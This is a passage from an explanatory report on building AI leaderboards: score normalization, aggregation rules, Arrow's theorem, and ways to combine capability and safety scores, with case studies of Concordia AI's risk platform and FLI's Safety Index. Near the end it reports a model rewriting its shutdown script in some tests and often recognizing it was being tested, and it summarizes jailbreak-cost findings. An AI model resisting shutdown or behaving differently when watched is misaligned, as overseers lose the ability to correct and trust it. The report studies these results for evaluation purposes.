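Gaps in one set of benchmarks can affect other evaluations that use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades companies, lists HELM Safety and the Center's benchmarks among its indicators of safety performance. If those suites miss a risk or include tests that nearly every model passes, some of that weakness carries over to the company grades.

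A better starting set for a general leaderboard would keep the virology, jailbreak and MASK tests and add OR-Bench for over-refusal, along with tests of reward hacking and indirect prompt injection for agents. It would include only one of the two tests set in fictional worlds until the correlation between them is known. The set would have seven benchmarks, one more than the Center used. A hospital could replace the fictional-world test with medical conversations that run over many turns, since its staff are more likely to encounter a model that gives in to a persistent patient than one that schemes.

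## Turning many scores into one ranking

Once a leaderboard's makers have chosen their benchmarks, they have a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. To get a single ranking out of it, they put the columns on a common scale (normalization) and then combine the scores in each row (aggregation). Either step can change which model comes first. Take three imaginary models and four benchmarks:

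| Model | Coding | Biology | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 65 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 70 | 58 |

A is far ahead in coding, C leads in biology and chemistry, and B never comes last.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

The simplest choice is to leave the scores as percentages, which assumes that a point is worth the same on every benchmark. Min-max scaling instead sets the worst model on each benchmark to 0 and the best to 1:

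min-max score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This assumes that the gap between the best and worst models matters equally on every benchmark, whether it is 40 points, as in coding, or 4, as in law. The standard score, which Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score, measures a model's distance from the average in units of the typical spread:

standard score = (x − mean) / standard deviation

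Here the assumption is that a typical difference between models matters equally everywhere. The averages come out as follows:

| Scale | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | 67.5 | 65.5 | 62.0 | A, B, C |
| Min-max | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | B, C, A |
| Standard score | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | B, C, A |

Both rescalings move A from first place to last. After min-max scaling, A's 20-point lead over B in coding counts no more than B's 2-point lead over A in law. That may be reasonable if small differences in law matter and the benchmark measures them precisely. But on a benchmark with 200 questions, 2 points is a difference of four questions, which may be luck, and min-max scaling stretches it to half the scale.

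### Rules for combining scores

The next table applies seven common rules to the raw scores. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks, and m is the number of models.

| Rule | Calculation | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 67.5 | 65.5 | 62.0 | A, B, C |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 66.4 | 65.4 | 61.4 | A, B, C |
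| Median | Middle score | 60 | 65 | 64 | B, C, A |
| Mean win rate | Average of (models beaten) / (m − 1) | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | B, C, A |
| Borda count | Total of models beaten | 3 | 5 | 4 | B, C, A |
| Pairwise majority | Benchmarks won, pair by pair | Loses to B 1–3, ties with C | Beats A 3–1, ties with C | Ties with both | None |
| Bradley–Terry | P(i beats k) = σ(θᵢ − θₖ) | −0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | B, C, A |

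With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one benchmark offsets a point lost on another. With the geometric mean, equal percentage gains count equally, so going from 50 to 55 in one subject helps as much as going from 90 to 99 in another. Multiplying every score in a column by 10 would not change the ranking. The geometric mean needs a meaningful zero, because a single score of 0 makes the whole mean 0. If the makers applied it to the min-max scores, A and C would tie at 0, since each is the worst model on at least one benchmark.

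The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest scores are, so A's coding score could be anything from 60 to 100 without changing A's median. With an even number of benchmarks, the makers also have to choose how to define the middle. They would usually average the two middle scores, which gives C a 64 and puts B first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the higher of the two, which would give C a 70 and put it first.

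Mean win rate and the Borda count use only the order of the models on each benchmark. Without ties, they produce the same ranking because one is a constant multiple of the other. Both give equal weight to each step in rank, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, uses the Borda count.

Pairwise majority compares models two at a time, and the model that scores higher on more benchmarks wins. In the example, it gives no proper ranking. C ties with both A and B, which suggests that all three are equal, but B beats A. An odd number of benchmarks would rule out such ties, provided no two models had the same score on any benchmark.

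Bradley–Terry gives each model one strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two models' strengths. The function σ is the same as in item response theory. The best fit gives B a 67% chance of beating A, although B won three times out of four, because the fit has only one strength per model to match all the results. Elo ratings use the same idea on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. B would be about 60 points above C, and A about 60 below. The original Elo method updates ratings after every game, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the games together. Both are useful when some pairs of models have met more often than others, as with votes on LMArena, because they account for the strength of each model's opponents. When every pair has met equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as mean win rate.

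An easy precaution is to rank the models twice, once with a rule that uses the size of the scores and once with a rule that uses only ranks. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) did this for a new Italian model in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*. Under both rules, the model ranked ahead of the other Italian models and behind some of the strongest international ones, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the choice between scores and ranks.

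### How a weaker model changes the order

Suppose a developer releases a model D that scores 49, 69, 69 and 57. It is one point worse than C on every benchmark, so nobody would choose it over C. The mean win rates change anyway:

| Model | Before D | After D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 = 0.375 | 5/12 = 0.417 |
| B | 5/8 = 0.625 | 7/12 = 0.583 |
| C | 4/8 = 0.5 | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| D | – | 4/12 = 0.333 |

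C overtakes B, although neither model has changed. Each beats the other on two benchmarks, so their order depends on how they do against the other models. C beats D on four benchmarks, while B beats D only on coding and law. The Borda count and Bradley–Terry would also put C first. C's developer could therefore gain a place by releasing a slightly worse copy of C.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used HELM's results to rank models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects by their average place on accuracy, speed and output length. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models. Then they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. *Beyond Arrow* reports such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

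HELM's makers originally chose mean win rate because their benchmarks used different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025 they switched to mean scores for HELM Capabilities. According to Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, they switched partly because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change too much when scores differ only slightly. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores. A drawback of the switch is that mean win rate was the hardest of four rules to rig in Gordienko and colleagues' tests.

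### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to leaderboards by treating models as candidates and benchmarks as voters. Their conditions are:

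- Non-dictatorship: no single benchmark decides the order of the models whatever the others show.
- Pareto efficiency: a model that beats another on every benchmark also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on their order on each benchmark, and not on any third model.
- Universality: the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of benchmark results.

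Mean win rate meets all of these except independence, as adding D showed. Ranking models by coding alone would meet independence, but it would make coding a dictator. Pairwise majority also meets independence, since it compares only two models at a time, but it can't always produce a ranking.

Besides ties, comparing models in pairs by majority can produce a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's formal logic questions. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Whichever model a leaderboard puts first, another one beats it on two of the three metrics. When they searched different combinations of metrics, they found cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

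Majority voting can still work, because Arrow's theorem is about rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and real results are more orderly. For example, with an odd number of metrics, cycles are impossible if we can arrange the models in a line so that each metric's ranking has a single peak and falls away on both sides. On MMLU's questions about human aging, such a line runs from GPT-4-1106-Preview through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5. Accuracy peaks at one end, speed at the other and length in the middle. The majority winner is GPT-4-0613, which beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

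Cycles are also impossible if every pair of metrics disagrees about the order of at most one pair of models. With an odd number of metrics, they are also impossible if every group of models can be split into two parts so that each metric ranks one part entirely above the other.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with many combinations of metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but only 80.8% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Of the 83 sets, 60 had only three to five models, and larger sets gave consistent rankings less often, so these figures probably overstate the rate for a full leaderboard. The high rate is compatible with the cycles in 51 subjects, because a subject was counted if it had even one cycle among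 the 22 models.

If there is no consistent ranking, they recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, a leaderboard can publish a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine learning tasks. Majority voting ranked all the models on 40 datasets and found a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was shorter than the full list. A winner or a shortlist is enough for a buyer who needs one good model, but not for a leaderboard that has to rank every model.

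### Using the size of the scores

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input, which Zhang and Hardt call ordinal. The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, which is cardinal because it also uses the size of the scores. The mean gives a consistent ranking for any set of scores, and it ranks one model above another whenever every benchmark does. Adding a model doesn't change the order of the existing ones. With or without D, the means of A, B and C are 67.5, 65.5 and 62.

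Arrow's independence condition, strictly worded, allows only the order of two models on each benchmark to affect their overall order. The mean fails this condition because it also uses the size of the scores. If A's coding score fell from 90 to 80, every benchmark would still rank the models in the same order, but A's mean would drop to 65 and B would take the lead.

Averaging requires points to be comparable across benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt warn that a benchmark with a much larger scale can dominate the total and, in practice, determine the ranking on its own. In the example, the raw average ranks the models in the same order as coding alone. Even when scales are similar, gains may be easier on one benchmark than on another, and the mean then rewards developers for working on the easier one.

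Rescaling can make the points more comparable, but it may bring back the dependence on other models. Suppose a faulty model E scores 50 in coding, 58 in law and 0 in both sciences. With min-max scaling, biology and chemistry now run from 0 to 70, so the 10-point gap between A and C is only a seventh of the range in each. Adding E raises A's average from 0.375 to 0.80 and leaves C's at 0.5, so A moves ahead of C. The makers could avoid this by using fixed limits. For multiple-choice questions with four options, they could set 25%, the average score from guessing, to 0 and a perfect score to 1.

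### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable real leaderboards are, which Arrow's theorem doesn't show. They define the diversity of a set of benchmarks as 1 minus Kendall's W, so diversity is 0 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

They measured sensitivity by looking for the most damaging change that leaves each benchmark's own ranking intact. For ordinal leaderboards, they kept the top 20% of models and searched for the group of weaker models whose addition would reorder them most. For cardinal ones, they calculated what would happen if random answers replaced part of a benchmark's answer key. If a share α of the key stays intact, a model's score s becomes

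αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score that the random answers give to every model. All the gaps between models shrink by the factor α, so this amounts to giving the benchmark less weight. In the example, randomizing half the coding key would cut A's coding lead over B from 20 points to 10, and B would win overall by half a point.

Among the seven cardinal suites tested, the more diverse ones were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that swapped places. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change swapped 54% of pairs. SuperGLUE, whose tasks resemble one another, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change swapped 12%. The correlation was weaker across eleven ordinal suites, at 0.61. Ten of those suites belong to HELM or its counterpart for image generation, so they are not very independent evidence.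 In more than half of the eleven, the worst change moved some model by at least half the length of the table.

These are worst cases, and some are extreme, since the search could leave as little as 1% of an answer key intact. When at least half of every key had to stay intact, which is like letting the weights differ by up to a factor of two, the share of swapped pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%, though one model still moved by 45% of the length of the table.

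The trade-off makes sense because no choice of weights can change the ranking if every benchmark puts the models in the same order. A suite made of copies of one benchmark would be perfectly stable but would add nothing to that benchmark. Instability is a warning that the total depends heavily on the makers' own choices. It isn't always a defect, and makers shouldn't remove it by choosing similar benchmarks. The warning is especially relevant to safety, because the four agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared had a diversity of 0.90 by this measure, higher than that of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Makers can measure the diversity and stability of their own suite with *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

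### Stated and effective weights

The weights that a leaderboard publishes are its nominal weights. As the Artificial Analysis index showed, benchmarks with equal nominal weights can have very different influence if their scores are spread differently. Influence also depends on how the benchmarks correlate. One way to capture both is to calculate each benchmark's share of the variance in the total:

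effective weight = w × Cov(x, T) / Var(T)

Here w is the nominal weight, x is the score on the benchmark and T is the total. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if x and T tend to rise together. The effective weights of all the benchmarks add up to 100%. For the raw averages of A, B and C they are:

| Benchmark | Nominal weight | Effective weight, raw scores | Effective weight, standard scores |
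|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25% | 177% | −50% |
| Biology | 25% | −44% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 25% | −44% | 50% |
| Law | 25% | 11% | 50% |

The raw average ranks the models in exactly the opposite order from biology and chemistry, even though those two benchmarks have half the nominal weight. Standard scores give every benchmark the same spread, but not the same influence. With standard scores, biology and chemistry reinforce each other, and the total correlates negatively with coding. These figures are unusually extreme because there are only three models. In a large table where most benchmarks correlate positively, few effective weights would be negative.

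Correlated benchmarks can also make one result count twice. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models and, in an appendix, combined four safety measures into a composite:

1. how often jailbreaks succeeded
2. how often replies were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
3. how much the jailbreaks raised the success rate of plain harmful requests
4. the difference between the success rates for cybercrime and for topics related to weapons of mass destruction

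The jailbreak success rate and the increase over plain requests have a correlation of 0.996, largely because plain requests rarely succeeded, so subtracting their success rate changes little. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, scores about 49 out of 100 on one measure and 47 on the other. The composite gives each of these measures a quarter of the weight, so half of it reflects essentially the same result.

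Pal scaled each measure from 0 to 100 with the min-max formula and took the geometric mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 and Qwen2.5-0.5B got 0, which mean only that they were the best and worst of the twelve models. Llama-3.2-1B got about 20. If Qwen2.5-0.5B were removed, Llama-3.2-1B would have the highest jailbreak success rate, so its score on that measure, and therefore its total, would fall to 0 even though its behavior had not changed. Pal points out the double counting and the dependence on which models are compared, and offers the composite only as a description. A leaderboard that published such a number without those warnings could easily mislead its readers.

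Double counting is sometimes reasonable. If biology and chemistry both matter to users, the two can together make up half the weight, even if they rank models identically. If the overlap is unintended, the leaderboard's makers can drop one benchmark, or average the two and give the result a single weight. Latent-ability scales such as Epoch AI's index set the weights with a statistical fit, which gives more weight to more informative benchmarks.

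### Publishing profiles instead of a total

In the example, C beats D on every benchmark, so any sensible rule will put C ahead of D. The order of A, B and C depends on the rule, since each is best at something. A total score hides these differences, while a profile, which lists the scores separately, lets a software company pick A and a chemistry laboratory pick C.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tests how much information total scores lose. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of about 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks, labeled by subject, skill and cultural context. Fifteen open-weights models answered roughly 33,000 of the English items. Of the 105 model pairs, 31 (29.5%) changed order between the science questions and the questions on art and sports. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

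The paper also looks at pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by no more than 5 points. The median difference in overall accuracy was only 1.24 points. But when the team averaged each pair's absolute differences across subjects, the median was 4.70 points, and across skills it was 5.02. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because differences in opposite directions cancel in overall accuracy but not in an average of absolute differences, so even random errors widen it. With so many questions, chance probably explains only a small part of the gap. Labeling errors also add noise, because an automatic classifier assigned the subjects and was right about 87% of the time.

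The mix of questions also affected the totals. The team repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, including one that copied the mix of subjects on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). A model's average English score varied by 3.39 points between the four mixes. For a simulated legal chatbot, the team chose law questions that required reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B came first on these, but the larger Qwen3-Next-80B led on a general mix. The questions used can therefore change which model is chosen, though this test doesn't show that Qwen3-30B would do better with actual clients.

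*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* still calls totals vital for following overall progress, and a table of 40 columns doesn't help much if a reader wants a quick answer. Profiles are also noisier because each category has fewer questions than the full set, so readers can mistake a lucky result for a specialty. A leaderboard can publish both the total and the profile, not sort by the total by default if the benchmarks disagree strongly, and let readers set their own weights.

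The leaderboard can also report how much the weights would have to change before two models swapped places. In the example, suppose coding has weight w and the other benchmarks share the rest equally. A leads by 20 points in coding and B leads by an average of 4 points elsewhere, so A wins on raw scores if 20w > 4(1 − w), or w > 1/6. B is therefore the better choice for someone who spends a tenth of their time on code, even though A tops the table.

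## Showing capability and safety together

Leaderboard makers can list safety results in a separate table, include them in the overall score, or use them to decide which models to rank. Three hypothetical models show how much this choice matters. X scores 90 on capability and 70 on safety, Y scores 50 and 60, and Z scores 40 and 85, where higher is better.

| Design | X | Y | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
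| Separate tables | 90 and 70 | 50 and 60 | 40 and 85 | X leads on capability, Z on safety |
| Equal-weight average | 80 | 55 | 62.5 | X, Z, Y |
| Minimum safety of 65, then capability | 90 | Fails | 40 | X, Z |
| Pareto frontier | On it | Off it | On it | X and Z, in no order |
| Risk score (capability × unsafe share) | 27 | 20 | 6 | X is the riskiest, then Y, then Z |

The unsafe share is 100% minus the safety score, so X's risk is 90 × 0.30 = 27 and Y's is 50 × 0.40 = 20. X has the higher risk even though its safety score is better. The risk score counts capability as a danger, while the other four designs count it as an advantage or leave the reader to judge it.

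### Separate tables

Separate tables for capability and safety leave readers to weigh one against the other. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has separate leaderboards for text, vision and the Risk Index. Gray Swan goes further and has published reports on 78 models, each with a separate result for each hazard. Separate results work well for readers who know which risks they care about, such as a bank's security team. But a model can lead the capability table with a very poor safety score, and anyone who looks only at that table won't find out. Leaderboard makers can reduce this problem by repeating the safety score as a column in the capability table.

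### One weighted average

An average lets developers make up for lost safety with extra capability. If X's capability score rose from 90 to 100 while its safety score fell from 70 to 61, its average would rise from 80 to 80.5. Its geometric mean would fall from 79.4 to 78.1, because the geometric mean penalizes uneven scores, but other gains in capability could still offset losses in safety.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. Z overtakes X only when safety gets more than 77% of the weight, and Y never does. An average is reasonable for someone who would accept the exchange, such as a company choosing a model for internal drafts, where an occasional bad answer does little harm. It is a poor choice when some failures are too serious for good coding scores to offset.

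### A minimum level of safety

A leaderboard can instead require a minimum safety score and rank only the models that reach it. With a minimum of 65, Y drops out and would stay out even if its capability rose to 100. With a minimum of 75, only Z is left. Developers get no credit for exceeding the minimum, so X's safety score could fall from 70 to 65 without X losing its place. This design suits people who have to approve or reject a model, such as a hospital's purchasing department or a regulator. The Artificial Analysis index applies the same idea to individual tasks, some of which score zero if the model violates a guardrail.

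Each serious risk needs its own minimum score. A model that scores 95 on bias and 45 on biological misuse averages 70, so it would meet an overall minimum of 65 despite its weak protection against biological misuse.

Deciding where to set the minimum is harder. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that consists entirely of defenses some developers already run in their products, so a company would find it hard to argue that the standard is impossible to meet. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

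An achievable standard may still be too low. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to score developers' written plans for managing severe risks. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would still score only 54%.

The minimum safety score can also rise with capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) cites the "AI-45° Law", a proposal that safety and capability should advance together, along a diagonal line on a graph of the two. If a leaderboard required a safety score at least as high as the capability score, X would fail (70 for safety against 90 for capability) and Y and Z would pass. But this rule depends on how the makers scale the scores, because there is no natural way to compare refusing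 70% of harmful requests with solving 90% of coding problems.

Thresholds for particular dangers avoid this comparison. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory sort models into green, yellow and red zones, using a method the laboratory developed with Concordia AI. Developers can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger protections and a controlled release. Developers should suspend work on a red-zone model, or its release, until they have reduced the risk. Some AI companies made similar promises. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that companies have backed away from commitments to release new systems only with safety measures that match the systems' capabilities.

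### A Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. X beats Y on both scores, so Y is off the frontier. X and Z each beat the other on one score, so both are on it. The leaderboard's makers don't have to weight the scores, and readers can choose their own trade-off among the models on the frontier. Buyers can use the frontier as a shortlist, and researchers can use it to see whether new models improve on both scores or gain on one while losing on the other.

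The frontier can include models that nobody would want. A program that refuses every request might score 0 on capability and 100 on safety, which would put it on the frontier. The frontier also excludes models that lose by a tiny margin. A model with scores of 89.9 and 69.9 would be excluded because of X, though the difference is probably meaningless.

Shortlists get longer as leaderboard makers add scores. If 20 models had unrelated capability and safety scores, an average of about 3.6 would be on the frontier. Adding an unrelated third score, such as price, would raise this to about 7.3. A frontier based on a dozen safety results might exclude hardly any models.

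### A risk score that rises with capability

A risk score is meant for people who want to know which model could do the most damage, such as regulators and security agencies. Its capability score should therefore measure dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, rather than general capability. If X scored 90 because it is good at translation and office work, multiplying that number by the unsafe share gives almost no information about the harm X could cause.

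Developers can then lower the score by making the model safer or by making it worse at the dangerous skill. They can also offset a rise in capability with an improvement in safety. If X's capability rose from 90 to 99, its unsafe share would have to fall from 30% to about 27.3% to keep the risk at 27.

The simple product takes the safety score at face value, although testers may miss some failures and attackers may remove some safeguards. A more cautious formula counts only a fraction k of the safety score:

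risk = C × (1 − k × S/100)

Here C is the capability score and S is the safety score. Suppose a fourth model, V, has a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 30. If k is 1, V is riskier than X, with a risk score of 42 compared with 27, but if k is 0.5, X is riskier, with 58.5 compared with 51. The order changes when k is two thirds, so which model looks more dangerous can depend on how much the makers trust their own safety tests.

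### Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, runs the best-developed public example of a risk score. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform opened with a report on the third quarter of 2025, covering models from 15 developers. The platform tracks four domains: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Within each domain, models get a Capability Score for dangerous skills and a Safety Score for refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or honesty. The first report included these benchmarks:

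| Benchmark | What it tests | Score it belongs to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge of cyberattacks | Capability | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software vulnerabilities | Capability | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Solving hacking challenges | Capability | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Capability | Four models beat human experts |
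| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Capability | Best model scored 71.5, human experts 79 |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Capability | Scores rose slightly |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | Safety | 40% of models refused over 80% of requests |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | Safety | 15% of models refused over 80% of requests |
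| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | Safety | 30% of models refused over 80% of requests |
| StrongREJECT | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | Safety | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Safety | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

The platform counts tests of dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, as capability tests, so a model's ignorance is not treated as a safeguard. But the two biology refusal tests give quite different results for the same models, so the biological Safety Score depends on how much each test counts. Honesty is only indirectly linked to loss of control. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

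The Risk Index combines the Capability Score and the Safety Score for each domain. It may not equal the simple product used for X and Y, and even similar formulas can rank the same models differently. To recalculate a published value, readers need the formula for the version of the platform that published it.

Concordia AI also publishes a Risk Pareto Frontier, which doesn't depend on the formula. A model is on it if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. This is the reverse of a buyer's frontier, because it shows which models to worry about. Of the three imaginary models, X and Y are on the risk frontier, but Z isn't, because X and Y are each more capable and less safe than Z. X is on both frontiers because it is the best choice for many buyers and also the model with the most dangerous capability.

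In the first report, the highest Risk Index recorded so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offense, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This record can never fall, even if every later model is safer. It is relevant to misuse, because an attacker can pick the riskiest model available, but it doesn't measure the risk of the typical model. The Risk Index stayed low in all four domains for the GPT and Claude families. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, it rose early and then declined in every domain except loss of control, where Grok's risk rose sharply.

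Most of the models on the risk frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. This is why the Risk Index should be shown with the capability and safety scores. With the simple product, a model with a safety score of 70 has a risk of 15 if its capability is 50, and 27 if its capability is 90, so the index nearly doubles without any change in the safeguards.

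More recent results are less uniform. The headline for the first quarter of 2026 in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety related to loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform came out on July 19, 2026, and in August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But a new version can bring new benchmarks or a new formula, so only a comparison within one version can show how much the models themselves changed.

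A Risk Index also depends on whether the testers include guardrails outside the model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a separate study that DeepSeek commissioned, tested one open-weights model with and without guardrails. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, depending on the risk. The shutdown figures are somewhat uncertain because the model often recognized that kind of test.

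The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas tested, including manipulation. Concordia AI warns that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without guardrails. With the simple product, a model with a capability of 60 and a safety score of 80 with guardrails has a risk of 12. If its safety score is 45 without guardrails, its risk is 33. A leaderboard that includes open-weights models should therefore show both risk values.

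Concordia AI works closely with some of the companies whose models it tests. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance for the assessment, but had no say over the findings. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has authors from both Concordia AI and Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the models that Concordia AI compared with DeepSeek's. Both ties are reasons to publish the formula and the results on each benchmark so that outsiders can check the ranking, though neither shows that the results are biased.

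### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence on each company, choose their own weights for the indicators, and grade each domain. The Institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
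|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The other three domains are risk assessment, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− 2.7. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02.

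Only four of the 37 indicators are model benchmarks or groups of benchmarks: HELM Safety, HELM AIR, TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's tests. All four are among the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. If the six domains had equal weight, and so did the indicators within each domain, benchmarks would make up about 7% of the total (4/9 × 1/6). The actual share is unknown because each expert chooses the weights.

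The Current Harms grades differ noticeably from the overall grades. Meta is fourth overall but has a D− in Current Harms, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both have a C−. Someone choosing a model may therefore learn more from the benchmark results than from the company's overall grade. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out, a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how a model will behave. The overall grade is more useful to investors, journalists and policymakers who want to compare companies' plans, whistleblower protections and openness to outside testing.

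The grades also depend on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four companies that didn't answer the Institute's survey, and they are also the bottom four in the ranking. They may take less care over safety, or the experts may have had less evidence in their favor. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organized. Axios notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, so a company could lose some credit for disagreeing with the Institute.

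Developers of open-weights models could object that the index puts them at a disadvantage. One indicator concerns protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training), and safeguards are much harder to protect once anyone can download the model. Openness also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model directly, but the index has no indicator devoted to those benefits. The experts could perhaps give credit for openness under support for outside safety research.

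This objection can explain only a small part of the low grades. With equal weighting, the fine-tuning indicator would make up about 2% of the total, while Mistral got an F in five of the six domains. The Institute advises Mistral to publish a full safety framework, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its weak benchmark results, all of which a company can do while releasing its model weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weights models, and both finished ahead of xAI.

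Expert grades are also hard to compare with scores from a fixed list of criteria. The Institute's experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it only 34%, the highest score of any company. The second assessment was done months earlier, and Anthropic changed its framework in between, so the difference doesn't show that either was wrong. But a minimum score of 50% would have rejected every company in the earlier assessment, while a minimum grade of C− would have let four through in the later one.

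## Keeping scores comparable as models and benchmarks change

A leaderboard that follows AI for several years has to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so leaderboard makers keep replacing them. Running every new benchmark on every old model would be expensive, and developers withdraw some old models. When Ho and colleagues collected results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, they had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about 80% were missing.

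### Why averaging the available scores fails

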